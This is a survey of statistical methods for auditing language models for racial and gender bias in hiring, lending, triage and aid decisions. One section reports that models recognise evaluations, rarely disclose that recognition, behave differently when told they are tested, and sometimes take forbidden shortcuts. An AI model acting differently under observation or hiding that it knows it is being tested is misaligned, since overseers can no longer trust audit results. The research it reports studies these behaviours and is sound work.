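When an audit covers several groups, researchers often report the spread, meaning the highest group's score minus the lowest. The spread tends to grow with the number of groups even if the model treats them all alike, just as the tallest and shortest of six people usually differ by more than two people do. Morla and colleagues calculated by how much. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, then

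expected spread of six scores / expected difference between two = 2.53*σ* / 1.13*σ* = 2.25.

If two runs of the same prompt differ by 4 points on average, six groups that the model treats identically will show an average spread of 9 points between the highest and lowest. In an early draft, Morla and colleagues compared a six-group spread with a two-run difference, got a ratio of about 2.4 and interpreted it as substantial bias. Nearly all of that apparent bias came from comparing six groups with only two runs.

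The same thing happens with yes-or-no decisions. If a model says yes at random 10 per cent of the time, two runs disagree 18 per cent of the time, but six runs include at least one disagreement 47 per cent of the time. Comparing six groups with six repeated runs corrects for this. In 40 sets of results, the spread exceeded the noise in 32 before this correction and in 10 after it. Most of those 10 involved a model that repeated itself almost exactly, which left too little noise for a meaningful comparison.

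These results come from AgentFairBench, which uses 24 invented job applicants, 12 loan applicants and 12 emergency patients, each of whom appears under male and female White, Black and Hispanic names. Four models, three of them from Anthropic, made 7,909 decisions and gave each case a score. The instructions varied, telling the model to decide at once, reason first or simulate a panel discussion.

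To test for group differences, the researchers shuffled the six group labels within each profile 10,000 times. If names don't matter, the real labels are as arbitrary as the shuffled ones, so the gap between the highest and lowest group averages should be about the same size with either set.

Four of 34 combinations of model, task and instruction showed a difference that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. All four were in hiring, and in each, applications with White men's names received the lowest average score, by 1.44 to 2.67 points out of 100. A difference that small can't be told from random variation for a single applicant, but it becomes detectable when it recurs across 24 applicants. In one of the four, Claude Sonnet advanced 50 per cent of the applications with White men's names and 65 per cent of those with Black women's names.

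The direction of a difference is less certain than its existence, because the shuffling test doesn't identify which group is the exception. In one result that narrowly missed significance, Black men's names came lowest, and the 4.5-point gap was the widest in the study. But White men's names came last both among the original 12 job applicants and among 12 that the researchers added later, which modestly supports the pattern.

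The lack of any significant result in lending and triage is weaker evidence. With 12 profiles and three runs each, the test had a 92 per cent chance of detecting a shift of 0.8 standard deviations of the noise, but only a 48 per cent chance of detecting a shift of 0.5. The differences in hiring were smaller than 0.5 standard deviations.

### No difference found, or no difference?

Like the Milwaukee survey, an audit of a model may find no significant difference only because the audit is too small. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, by Young and Matthews, contains both strong and weak null results.

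In the first study, four open models read six cases of acute pain, rated the pain from 0 to 10 and chose a treatment. The patient was a man or a woman of one of four races, which the prompt either stated or signalled through a name. The researchers compared each of the other seven identities with a White man in the same case, and no difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

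Each comparison used 30 or 60 pairs of answers, but all of them came from the same six cases. When the researchers treated the case as the unit of analysis, some intervals for strong opioids reached 25 percentage points below zero and others 20 above it. The study could therefore have missed a model that prescribed strong opioids to Black patients 20 percentage points less often. The evidence about pain ratings was better because they varied much less, and every difference in ratings was clearly smaller than one point.

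Six cases are too few to produce a significant result after correcting for seven comparisons. Even if all six lean the same way, the p-value is 0.031, because that would happen by chance 2 times in 64. Under Holm's procedure, the smallest of the seven p-values must be below about 0.007 for any result to be significant.

The second study added 50 cases written by a clinician and covered 17 models in 24 configurations, some with reasoning on and some with it off. Of 1,386 comparisons, 25 had a p-value below 0.05, and none remained significant after correction across the whole study. When Young and Matthews corrected only for the seven comparisons within each model, setting and outcome, six remained significant, all in favour of Black patients. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, rated Black men's pain 0.15 points higher than White men's. Someone auditing that model alone would have reported this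 as a finding, although a difference of that size would hardly matter to a patient.

The extra cases made the opioid results more precise, but not as precise as the ratings. For 9 of 238 comparisons, the researchers still couldn't rule out a difference of 10 points in how often the model offered an opioid. In about half of the configurations, the model offered one to the White man at least 95 per cent of the time, so it could hardly have offered one more often to anyone else.

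### Testing for equivalence

In an ordinary significance test, researchers assume there is no difference and look for evidence against that assumption. In an equivalence test, they assume instead that the difference is at least a certain size, called the margin. *Making 'null effects' informative* points out that a test on a sample cannot show that a difference is exactly zero, but can show that any difference is probably too small to matter.

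Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain the usual method, which uses two one-sided tests. The first checks whether the researcher can reject a difference above the margin in one direction, and the second does the same for the opposite direction. If both differences are rejected at the 5 per cent level, the researcher concludes that the groups are equivalent for practical purposes. Checking whether the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely inside the margins gives the same result.

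The table applies a margin of 1 point to the hiring counts from Gao and colleagues. The last row shows what GPT-5.4-mini's result would look like in an audit with one-twentieth as many pairs.

| Model | Race gap, points | 90% interval | Significant gap? | Within 1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.87 to +2.38 | Yes | No |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | −0.91 to −0.48 | Yes | Yes |
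| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | −0.43 to +0.15 | No | Yes |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 1,200 pairs | −0.14 | −1.43 to +1.15 | No | No |

An ordinary test gives the same result for the last two rows, but only the larger audit provides evidence that the gap is small. Claude Haiku 4.5's gap is real but smaller than the margin. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends equivalence tests for compliance audits because ordinary tests flag trivial gaps in large datasets and miss serious ones in small ones. Under an equivalence test, a company can't pass just by supplying too little data.

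The result depends on the margin, and the 1-point margin here is only an illustration. For an employer that screens 100,000 applicants from each group, a 1-point gap would mean a difference of 1,000 callbacks. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends setting the margin beforehand, based on the smallest effect that would matter, because a researcher who has seen the data can always find a margin wide enough to show equivalence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) therefore treats margins taken from the data only as limits on how large an effect could be, and does not use them to declare equivalence.

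Young and Matthews added the equivalence tests to their first study after reviewers had seen a draft. They call their one-point margin generous. It is half the change in pain that clinicians usually consider important. More convincingly, 237 of the 238 rating differences on the clinician's cases were also equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point.

Vohra and Ravikiran set their margins in advance to match the effect sizes published in an earlier audit. When models ranked job applicants, they could rule out a penalty that large. For loan applicants and emergency patients, they could neither detect such a penalty nor rule it out.

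### Planting a known difference

Researchers can check an audit by adding a disparity of known size and seeing whether the audit measures it correctly. Vohra and Ravikiran shifted one group in their triage rankings by 0.10 and 0.50 positions, and estimated the shifts at 0.08 and 0.48. But the margin of error around 0.08 included zero, so the audit couldn't reliably detect a disparity that small.

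A disparity planted to test an audit should be about as large as the ones the audit is meant to detect. Morla and colleagues checked their software with a simulated model that took 25 points off the scores of applicants with Black women's names, and the software detected the penalty. That penalty was roughly ten times the differences they found in real models, so the check provides little evidence that the software can detect small differences.

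Altering the answers tests only the calculations that follow. In *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), researchers planted the disparity in the model itself. They trained it to recognise toxic comments but flipped some of the training labels on comments about Black people, so that it learned to judge those comments less accurately. They could then compare an audit's estimate with a gap they knew was there.

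A precise audit can still produce a meaningless result if the model isn't doing the task. In a pilot for the pain study, each case included the patient's own rating, such as 9 out of 10, and the models repeated that number in 61 to 100 per cent of their answers. The differences between groups were almost zero and would have passed an equivalence test, but the models were mostly copying a number instead of assessing pain. Young and Matthews removed the ratings before the main study.

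## Does the form of the test change the result?

An auditor can ask a model to score applicants one at a time, accept or reject each one, rank several, or divide money among them. These formats can give conflicting results. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) describes an audit in which GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B preferred female names when choosing among job candidates, but suggested lower salaries for women than for equally qualified men when they saw one candidate at a time. That audit changed both the question and the number of candidates, so it couldn't show which change mattered.

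### Rating and ranking requests for aid

Lukk varied these choices separately. He wrote 15 stories of people asking for help with medical bills, rent or education, based on common themes in 1.3 million campaigns on the fundraising site GoFundMe. Each story had five versions, which gave different causes for the hardship, such as a layoff or the person's own drinking. Lukk signalled race and gender with names that people rate as similarly competent and hard-working. This produced 600 different requests.

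Fourteen models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, rated each request on its own from 1 to 5. They also received requests in groups of two to five. In one task they ranked the requests in each group by priority, and in another they divided $10,000 among them. The table compares each minority group with White claimants and gives 95 per cent intervals in brackets. Positive numbers mean the models favoured the minority group.

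| Group | Rating, points | Ranking, positions |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 (0.05 to 0.14) | no clear difference |
| Hispanic | +0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | −0.044 (−0.090 to 0.002) |
| Asian | +0.05 (0.005 to 0.09) | −0.067 (−0.116 to −0.017) |

A stable preference for minority claimants would have raised their rankings as well as their ratings, but Asian claimants ranked lower than White ones, and Hispanic claimants probably did too. Black claimants lost their advantage, but the models did not clearly penalise them. All these effects are small. A difference of 0.067 positions amounts to dropping one place in about one ranking out of fifteen.

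### How to hide the comparison

Lukk also compared transparent and disguised audits. In a transparent prompt, Emily Johnson, Aisha Washington, Maria Reyes and Young Kim might send identical appeals. In a disguised prompt, each tells a different story, so the names are no longer the only difference. But then Emily might get more money only because her story is more urgent.

To separate the two, Lukk rotated the names and stories over sets of four prompts, using an arrangement called a Graeco-Latin square:

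| | First request | Second request | Third request | Fourth request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | White, story 1 | Black, story 2 | Hispanic, story 3 | Asian, story 4 |
| Prompt 2 | Black, story 3 | White, story 4 | Asian, story 1 | Hispanic, story 2 |
| Prompt 3 | Hispanic, story 4 | Asian, story 3 | White, story 2 | Black, story 1 |
| Prompt 4 | Asian, story 2 | Hispanic, story 1 | Black, story 4 | White, story 3 |

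Across the four prompts, each race appears once with each story and once in each position. Each story also appears once in each position, so neither a strong story nor a good place in the list can help one race more than another.

Suppose a model ignores names and gives $4,000 to story 1, $3,000 to story 2, $2,000 to story 3 and $1,000 to story 4. Each race then receives $2,500 on average. If the model instead adds $90 to the White claimant's amount in every prompt, taking $30 from each of the others, the White average rises to $2,590 and the other averages fall to $2,470. The $120 gap is clear in the averages but hard to notice in any single prompt, where the amounts differ by thousands of dollars between stories.

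The typical model always divided the money equally in transparent prompts where only race or gender differed. In disguised prompts, it did so in 2 per cent of the race prompts and 28 per cent of the gender prompts. The average racial gap was $36 in transparent prompts and $121 in disguised ones, while the average gender gap was $25 and $102 respectively. The $121 gap is about 5 per cent of an equal four-way share, which is $2,500.

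These averages measure the size of each model's gap and ignore its direction, so $121 does not mean that minority claimants received $121 less. Chance differences also raise such an average instead of cancelling out. Chance has little effect when a model splits the money equally, so part of the increase from $36 to $121 could be noise. Most of the $36 probably came from a few models, such as Grok 4.20, which split the money equally in only about a third of the transparent race prompts.

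The cause of a person's hardship mattered much more than race or gender. People whose hardship came from outside events received $469 more on average than those who had caused it themselves.

### The same names in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal between rating and ranking also occurs in decisions that regulators watch more closely. They assigned the 40 names that Lukk had used to 12 job applicants, 12 loan applicants and 12 emergency patients from AgentFairBench. Five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, answered 40,726 requests in all. The models gave ratings, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked applicants in groups of four. They did not divide money, so the study can't confirm or refute Lukk's dollar figures.

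Before collecting data, the researchers chose their main test, which was whether Black job applicants, compared with White ones, did better in ratings than in disguised rankings. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to +0.17. They also planned 36 comparisons, covering Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants in three domains and three formats. None was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

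That result alone is weak evidence against a reversal, because the interval for the main test includes one as large as Lukk's. The equivalence tests are more informative. Vohra and Ravikiran used Lukk's results as the margins, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings.

Models rated Black job applicants 0.047 points higher than White ones, and the researchers could rule out a gap larger than 0.084. So the preference was smaller than the one Lukk found, but it may not have been zero. Models also rated Black loan applicants 0.045 points higher. Both intervals excluded zero before the correction, and both gaps were in the same direction as the one Lukk found in ratings.

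For rankings in hiring, the first 150 groups of applicants gave an estimate that was too imprecise, so the researchers added 600 more. With all 750 groups, they could rule out a gap of more than 0.052 positions between Black and White applicants in either direction. They had set the margin before adding the groups. They disclose that they decided to add them after seeing the first result.

They could not rule out such a gap in lending or triage. The smallest ranking gap they could reliably detect was 0.132 positions in lending, about twice the margin, and 0.232 in triage, about three and a half times the margin. When they planted disparities in the triage rankings, they could reliably detect a shift of 0.25 positions, which they estimated at 0.19, but their estimate for a shift of 0.05 was indistinguishable from zero.

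### Why the two studies might disagree

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Lukk found a clear ranking penalty only for Asian claimants, while Vohra and Ravikiran's main test and their larger ranking sample compared Black applicants with White ones. Their most precise result rules out a penalty for Black applicants, but Lukk did not report one. They also compared Asian job applicants across the two formats and found no reversal, though the interval (−0.29 to +0.24 standard deviations) does not rule out a small one.

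The studies also treated ties differently. Lukk required every claimant to have a different rank and counted ties as invalid. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, because a model forced to rank identical applications has to choose arbitrarily. They suggest this forced choice may have caused part of Lukk's reversal.

Forced choices between identical requests seem unlikely to explain most of the Asian penalty. By their own calculation from Lukk's data, the penalty was 0.050 positions in transparent prompts and 0.075 in disguised ones. If forced choices had caused the penalty, it should have been larger in the transparent prompts.

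Another possibility is that requests for aid produce different behaviour from job applications. To check, Vohra and Ravikiran gave Lukk's requests to their own five models. Asian claimants ranked 0.064 positions lower than White ones, almost exactly as in Lukk's study, and Black claimants received higher ratings. Both intervals included zero, so this is only weak evidence that the materials matter. The researchers don't know which feature of the requests would be responsible.

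Lukk's margins of error may also be too small. His analysis allowed for differences between models, while Vohra and Ravikiran's main analysis also allowed for differences between individual names, applications and groups of applicants. With only five names for each combination of race and gender, one unusual name could noticeably affect a group's average.

### First on the list

In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings, being listed first raised an applicant's rank by about 0.11 positions. This was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of race or gender. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance, so list position mattered about as much as race or gender, and possibly more.

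An auditor who always listed the White applicant first could therefore create a gap larger than the ranking penalty that Lukk found, even if the model ignored race. Rotating the applicants' positions removes this problem.

Vohra and Ravikiran nearly reported a false effect. They reworded the instructions for rating job applicants, and under one new wording, applicants with Black names averaged 3.01 and those with White names 3.43. The two groups had been almost equal under the original wording, so a harmless paraphrase seemed to have created a large penalty for Black names.

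The cause was how names were paired with applications, not the paraphrase. To save requests, the researchers had tested the new wording on only some combinations of names and applications. Their schedule went through the names in a regular pattern that kept matching the same names with the same applications, so the Black names appeared more often on weaker applications. Under the original wording, the applications that now carried Black names had averaged 2.96, and those that now carried White names 3.39.

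When the researchers reassigned the names so that every application had the same number from each group, the averages were 3.23 for Black names and 3.17 for White names. The new wording had made no detectable difference. But they tested only two paraphrases in one domain, so other changes of wording could still matter.

Two other format changes had little clear effect. Models gave similar results when they recorded decisions through a software function instead of typing a number. When the researchers let two models reason before rating job applicants, the small advantage for Black applicants shrank from 0.075 points to 0.009, but this test was exploratory and the change could be due to chance.

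### Can models recognise the test?

Lukk suggests that models may split money equally because they detect that they are being tested. Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models often detect when they are being evaluated. Vohra and Ravikiran adapted Needham and colleagues' method. In a new conversation, they showed each model a request it had already answered and asked what the request was for.

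In one version of the question, they had the model choose from a list of possible purposes that included "a test of fairness or demographic bias", and in the other it answered in its own words. They also included two kinds of control prompt with no racial comparison. One showed the same application four times with different hobbies or neighbourhoods, and the other showed four different applications with names from the same racial group.

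| Prompt | Models tied all four | Called it a fairness test, own words | Called it a fairness test, from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same application, four races | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Same application, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Different applications, four races | 0% | 2% | 70% |
| Different applications, one race | 0% | 5% | 74% |

The list clearly prompted the models to choose the fairness option, since they chose it for 74 per cent of prompts that contained no racial comparison. The answers in the models' own words are therefore better evidence that the disguise worked. But the 2 per cent figure may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a report from the AI policy think tank IAPS, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per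 cent of interactions. The 2 per cent figure also depends on the keywords used to decide whether an answer described a fairness test, a method nobody had checked independently.

When models described single-applicant requests in their own words, none called them fairness tests. This is reassuring for the many hiring audits that show one résumé at a time, although models did choose the fairness option from the list for some of these requests.

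### Why a tie reveals so little

A model could rank four identical applications equally for at least three reasons. It may have no racial preference, it may have one but suppress it because the test is obvious, or it may be following the instruction that equal applications can share a rank. Any of these would produce a tie, so the tie can't show which is correct. It does show that the model treats people equally when their applications are identical and side by side, but employers rarely receive such applications.

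Models don't seem to reserve ties for sensitive traits, because they also tied every time on Vohra and Ravikiran's hobby prompts. Lukk thought that equal splitting was specific to race and gender, because models almost never split the money equally when only the cause of hardship differed. But a hobby is a better comparison, because it is irrelevant to the decision, like race, whereas the cause of someone's hardship can be a reason to give them more or less.

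The hobby prompts still don't show whether recognition causes the ties, because models usually described those prompts as fairness tests too. Every prompt with identical applications was also easy to recognise as a test. An auditor could separate the effect of recognition from that of identical applications by taking disguised prompts and telling the model in half of them that the purpose is to test for racial bias. If the gap shrank only in that half, knowing the purpose would be the likely cause.

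### Do models behave differently when they know?

Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, found that prompts resembling a bias test change how models write about gender. They gave six open models descriptions of people, such as someone with a moustache, and measured how likely each model was to use "he", "she" or "they". Some prompts mentioned gender or included instructions common in tests, and others did not. The models used "they" more and "he" less with the more test-like prompts. Gao and Kreiss also reworded two existing tests to draw more attention to gender, which changed the measured bias and sometimes reversed its direction.

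This doesn't prove that the models detected the test. Gao and Kreiss point out that a model may have learned from its training text that questions about gender bias usually go with neutral language. They also changed the question in some prompts, asking for a "gendered pronoun" rather than any word that comes to mind.

Newer experiments tell models about the test directly. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how models working on long tasks respond to warnings and restrictions. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was meant to measure changed the results substantially. A false description moved them in the opposite direction from a true one. If fairness audits work the same way, the danger is that a prompt reveals its purpose, not that it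 looks artificial.

Other recent models may react to the mention of a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the effect of adding one line telling Claude Fable 5.2 that its task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. With that line, the share of attempts in which the model took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34 to 7 per cent. The line made little difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose share fell from 57 to 53 per cent. The author calls the results very tentative, and they come from one artificial task.

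However, tests don't always make models look better. All six models that Hsu and Arnesen studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, so an auditor who suspects a model has recognised a fairness test can't assume that its true gap is larger than the measured one.

Models also seem to be recognising tests more often. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American ones within a few months. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during its safety tests and judged that awareness of being tested had influenced a choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures but objects that Anthropic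 gave little indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. None of this evidence concerns hiring or lending, so it shows only that recognition could affect a fairness audit.

### Employers who suspect a fake applicant

Researchers who audit employers have always had to hide the test, for instance by varying the résumés or sending them on different days. A disguised prompt similarly hides the test from a model, while a transparent prompt is more like handing an employer two copies of one résumé with different names at the top.

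An employer who suspects that an applicant is fictitious may ignore the application. If one employer in five ignored both applications in a pair for this reason, a true gap of 3 percentage points would appear as 2.4. An employer who fears a lawsuit might instead treat both applicants alike, as some landlords do when they suspect a tester. Both reactions would make discrimination look rarer than it is.

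A model usually has to answer, so it can't ignore an application that looks suspicious. Each conversation starts afresh, so the model can't detect a pattern in similar applications that arrive over several weeks, and the auditor only has to make each prompt look ordinary by itself.

Gao and Kreiss suggest borrowing methods from psychology, where people also change their behaviour once they guess what a study is about. Psychologists often add unrelated questions to hide the ones that matter, and an auditor could mix ordinary requests into a test in the same way. An auditor could also start with real requests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper, describes testing a new model on people's conversations with an earlier one, with identifying details removed. An auditor could add different names to such conversations and compare the answers, and little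 else in the prompt would suggest a test.

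## Do test results carry over to deployed systems?

Most audits of employers cover advertised, entry-level jobs and stop at the callback, so their results may not hold for a whole job search. Audits of language models have a similar limit. A company that screens applicants with a model adds its own instructions and cut-offs, may use the model to summarise résumés instead of judging them, and usually has staff who act on the result. Any of these could shrink, enlarge or reverse a gap found with a simple prompt.

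### Where people apply

In *Detecting Discrimination*, Heckman argued that the harm to workers depends on the level of discrimination at the firms where they end up working, not the average level among all firms. Suppose half of all firms treat applicants equally and the other half have a callback gap of 10 points. An auditor who samples firms at random will find an average gap of 5 points. But if Black workers send 80 per cent of their applications to the fair firms, they face an average gap of only 2 points.

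Workers can do this only if they know which firms to avoid, and Kline and colleagues couldn't confidently tell most of their firms apart even with more than 80,000 applications. If the biased half pays better, Black workers who avoid it also lose income without ever receiving a rejection.

### After the callback

Quillian, Lee and Oliver (2020) looked at what happens later, in *Evidence from Field Experiments in Hiring Shows Substantial Additional Racial Discrimination after the Callback*. They combined twelve experiments that continued to the job offer, with more than 13,000 applications. Majority applicants received 53 per cent more callbacks than comparable minority applicants, but 145 per cent more job offers. The difference between these figures comes from the later stages:

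2.45 / 1.53 = 1.60.

Among applicants who got a callback, those from the majority group were about 60 per cent more likely to get an offer. The researchers also found that discrimination before the callback only weakly predicted discrimination after it, so multiplying a callback gap by a fixed number does not give a sound estimate of the gap in offers. Experiments that measure offers also need live testers, who are harder to match than written applications.

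### Adding a company and a cut-off

Karvonen and Marks (2025) found in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that a model's gap can change before any recruiter is involved. They put different names on real résumés for information technology jobs and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination, and they averaged the results across the four. When the prompt was otherwise bare, the racial and gender gaps were close to zero.

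The researchers then added a company's name and location, and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White ones. For Mistral Small 24B, an open model, the gap rose from 2 points to 11. The largest of these average gaps was about 12 points, although the gap under a single instruction reached as high as 15. Every gap favoured Black or female candidates.

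Meta's description included phrases such as "people from all backgrounds", which might have encouraged the models to favour minorities. But when the researchers removed all such phrases, the gaps stayed about the same size.

Asking the three commercial models to explain their reasoning first removed the gap with Meta's details. It came back when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in the top 10 per cent. (Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under this rule, so the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead.)

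A cut-off can change the gap even if a model's preference stays the same. Suppose a model's scores follow a bell curve and it gives one group a bonus of a quarter of a standard deviation:

| Accepted without the bonus | Accepted with the bonus | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97% | 2 points |
| 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| 10% | 15% | 5 points |

An auditor who tests at a 95 per cent acceptance rate would badly underestimate the gap at an employer that accepts half of its applicants. If one group's scores are more spread out than the other's, the gap can change further as the cut-off moves. Adding company details to a prompt may also make it look less like a test.

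These models are old, and 12 points is not a good estimate for current ones. *Minimal But Conditional* tested language about company culture on three newer models and found very small gaps throughout. Karvonen and Marks also acknowledge that most of their prompts lacked a detailed job description, which a real screening system would normally have.

### A college as a cue

Employers sometimes remove names from résumés to prevent discrimination. Karvonen and Marks tested whether this is enough by adding one line to anonymous résumés saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The colleges were Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly white and in the same cities. Changing only the college produced significant gaps in favour of candidates linked to the Black colleges.

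The models' written reasoning gave no sign of this kind of influence. For results with significant gaps, the researchers searched the explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, but found no mention of race or gender. They also found none in the explanations for 63 résumés where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the demographic cue. A recruiter reading these explanations would have seen only ordinary reasons for accepting or rejecting the candidate.

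### Editing what the model represents

Karvonen and Marks also changed the models' activations, the lists of numbers that each layer uses to represent each token of text. They ran prompts about Black and White people through a model and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and an activation's position along it indicates which race the model has detected.

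They then moved every activation to the midpoint between the groups along that direction:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*,

where *v* is the original activation, *u* is the direction, scaled to length 1, and *b* is the midpoint. If White prompts average 4 along the direction and Black prompts average 2, the edit sets every activation to 3 and leaves the rest of its content alone. The researchers did the same for gender.

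Editing the activations of four open models cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and usually to below 1. Scores on a broad test of knowledge fell by less than half a point for two models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two. An employer that uses a commercial model through an online service can't make this edit, because it has no access to the activations.

The college test is the most informative about the cause, because the researchers had found the direction using names, yet the edit also reduced the college gap. This suggests that the models treated the college as a sign of race and weren't reacting only to its prestige or location. But names also suggest social class, so the direction may represent more than race. The test also doesn't explain why the models favoured Black candidates, or why adding company details led them to do so.

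### When a model writes the summary

Some employers use a model to summarise each résumé for a recruiter or another model. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four small or older models write nearly a million such summaries. They used 1,073 invented résumés and changed only the name, which signalled one of eight combinations of race and gender. Each summary had three sentences of facts and a fourth assessing how well the applicant suited the job. The summaries almost never included the applicant's name or gender.

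The factual sentences barely changed with the name, but the fourth sentence sometimes did. For one chief executive applicant, Llama mentioned "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and "staff management" under a Black man's. The second phrase sounds more like something the applicant has already done.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini and Gemma score the applicants from 1 to 10. They calculated how often two versions of the same applicant would fall on opposite sides of a pass mark of 6. If *k* of the eight versions pass, then

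flip rate = *k*(8 − *k*) / 28.

The table gives average flip rates for the summaries that Gemma wrote.

| What the scoring model read | GPT-4o-mini | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé with the name | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Fourth sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| Whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

When the models read résumés, they scored some groups systematically higher than others. When they read only the fourth sentence, the group differences were negligible, but scores for the same applicant varied more, which an auditor who compared only group averages would have missed.

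However, much of the instability has little to do with names. In 72 to 88 per cent of the cases where a new name changed the wording of the fourth sentence unusually strongly, running the same name again also did. The flip rates include this noise. Nghiem and colleagues suggest that employers run each application twice and send those with unstable results to a person. The whole summary is also closer to what a recruiter would read, and it made decisions less stable with only one of the two scoring models.

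### Does the decision respond to qualifications?

A system can treat matched applicants alike because its assessments barely change with anything in a résumé. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) checked for this in *Can AI Judge You?*, an audit of four recent open models. They wrote 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India, and added or removed qualifications so that they knew which version was stronger. The models assessed the résumés through six interfaces: a yes or no, a score from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two candidates and a ranking of four.

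For a software job, the average score MiniMax-M3 gave applications fell from 72 to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications. But when it had to answer yes or no, it shortlisted every version every time. A callback gap of zero in those yes-or-no answers would be very weak evidence of equal treatment, since even removing required qualifications didn't change them.

When comparing two candidates, all four models picked the stronger one more often if that candidate came second. When the stronger candidate came first, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked that candidate less than half the time.

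Roy and colleagues also compared surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes with other Indian surnames, and found no significant difference overall. Some individual cases did show large differences. For example, GPT-OSS-120B scored one weakened résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. But the researchers picked these examples after seeing the results, and other examples went the opposite way, so the differences may be noise. The surname test used scores from 0 to 100, so it doesn't show whether names matter more when a model chooses between two people.

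### How people respond to the advice

Employers often leave the final decision to a recruiter, who could correct a biased recommendation or adopt it. Roy and colleagues cite a résumé-screening experiment by Wilson and colleagues (2025) with 528 participants. The participants chose candidates of different races about equally often when they had no AI advice or unbiased AI advice. When the simulated AI favoured one group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90 per cent of the time.

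The 90 per cent figure comes from strongly biased advice. Most current models have gaps of a point or two, and a recruiter may not notice or follow such a faint pattern. The experiment still shows that a human reviewer is not a reliable safeguard.

Letting people overrule the software more often would not necessarily solve the problem either. Roy and colleagues also cite research that found hires stayed in the job for less time when managers made exceptions to test-based recommendations. Recruiters have their own biases. To measure the combined effect of recruiter and model, an auditor could give recruiters matched applications, randomly vary whether they see the model's advice, and compare the gaps in their final decisions.

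### Selection rates and matched pairs

Companies and regulators usually audit hiring software by comparing the real applicants it selects:

selection-rate ratio = selection rate of one group / selection rate of the most selected group.

Under the four-fifths rule, from US federal guidelines of 1978, a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. This differs from a matched-pair test because the groups' real applicants may differ in qualifications. In the next table, a program selects 60 per cent of strong applicants and 20 per cent of weak ones. Half of group A's applicants are strong. In the second row, the program also lowers every group B applicant's chance of selection by 10 percentage points.

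| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Ratio | Matched-pair gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program ignores group, 25% of B are strong | 40% | 30% | 0.75 | 0 points |
| Program penalises B, 75% of B are strong | 40% | 40% | 1.00 | 10 points |

The first program treats matched applicants identically but fails the four-fifths rule, while the second passes despite penalising everyone in group B. The ratio of selection rates can reveal disadvantages already present in the résumés. A matched pair excludes those disadvantages, so it isolates the program's response to the cue.

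A ratio can also pass the four-fifths rule despite a clear callback gap. The contact rates in Kline and colleagues' audit give a ratio of 0.92, well above the 0.8 threshold, while Bertrand and Mullainathan's callback rates give 0.67.

An auditor can use both methods. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, combine them in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. They tried nine measures on software that ranks candidates, using 100 invented candidates and altered copies of them. Two measures produced borderline warnings, one of them for a version with no demographic cue. Since a warning can occur without such a cue, it justifies further investigation but doesn't prove bias.

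### A public employment service in Barcelona

Independent audits of working systems are rare. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) notes that a review of vendors' fairness claims found the evidence limited and impossible for outsiders to compare. One exception is Galdón-Clavell's *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies at Barcelona Activa, a public agency that matches job seekers with employers. The data run from 2017 to 2022, so they mostly predate today's language models.

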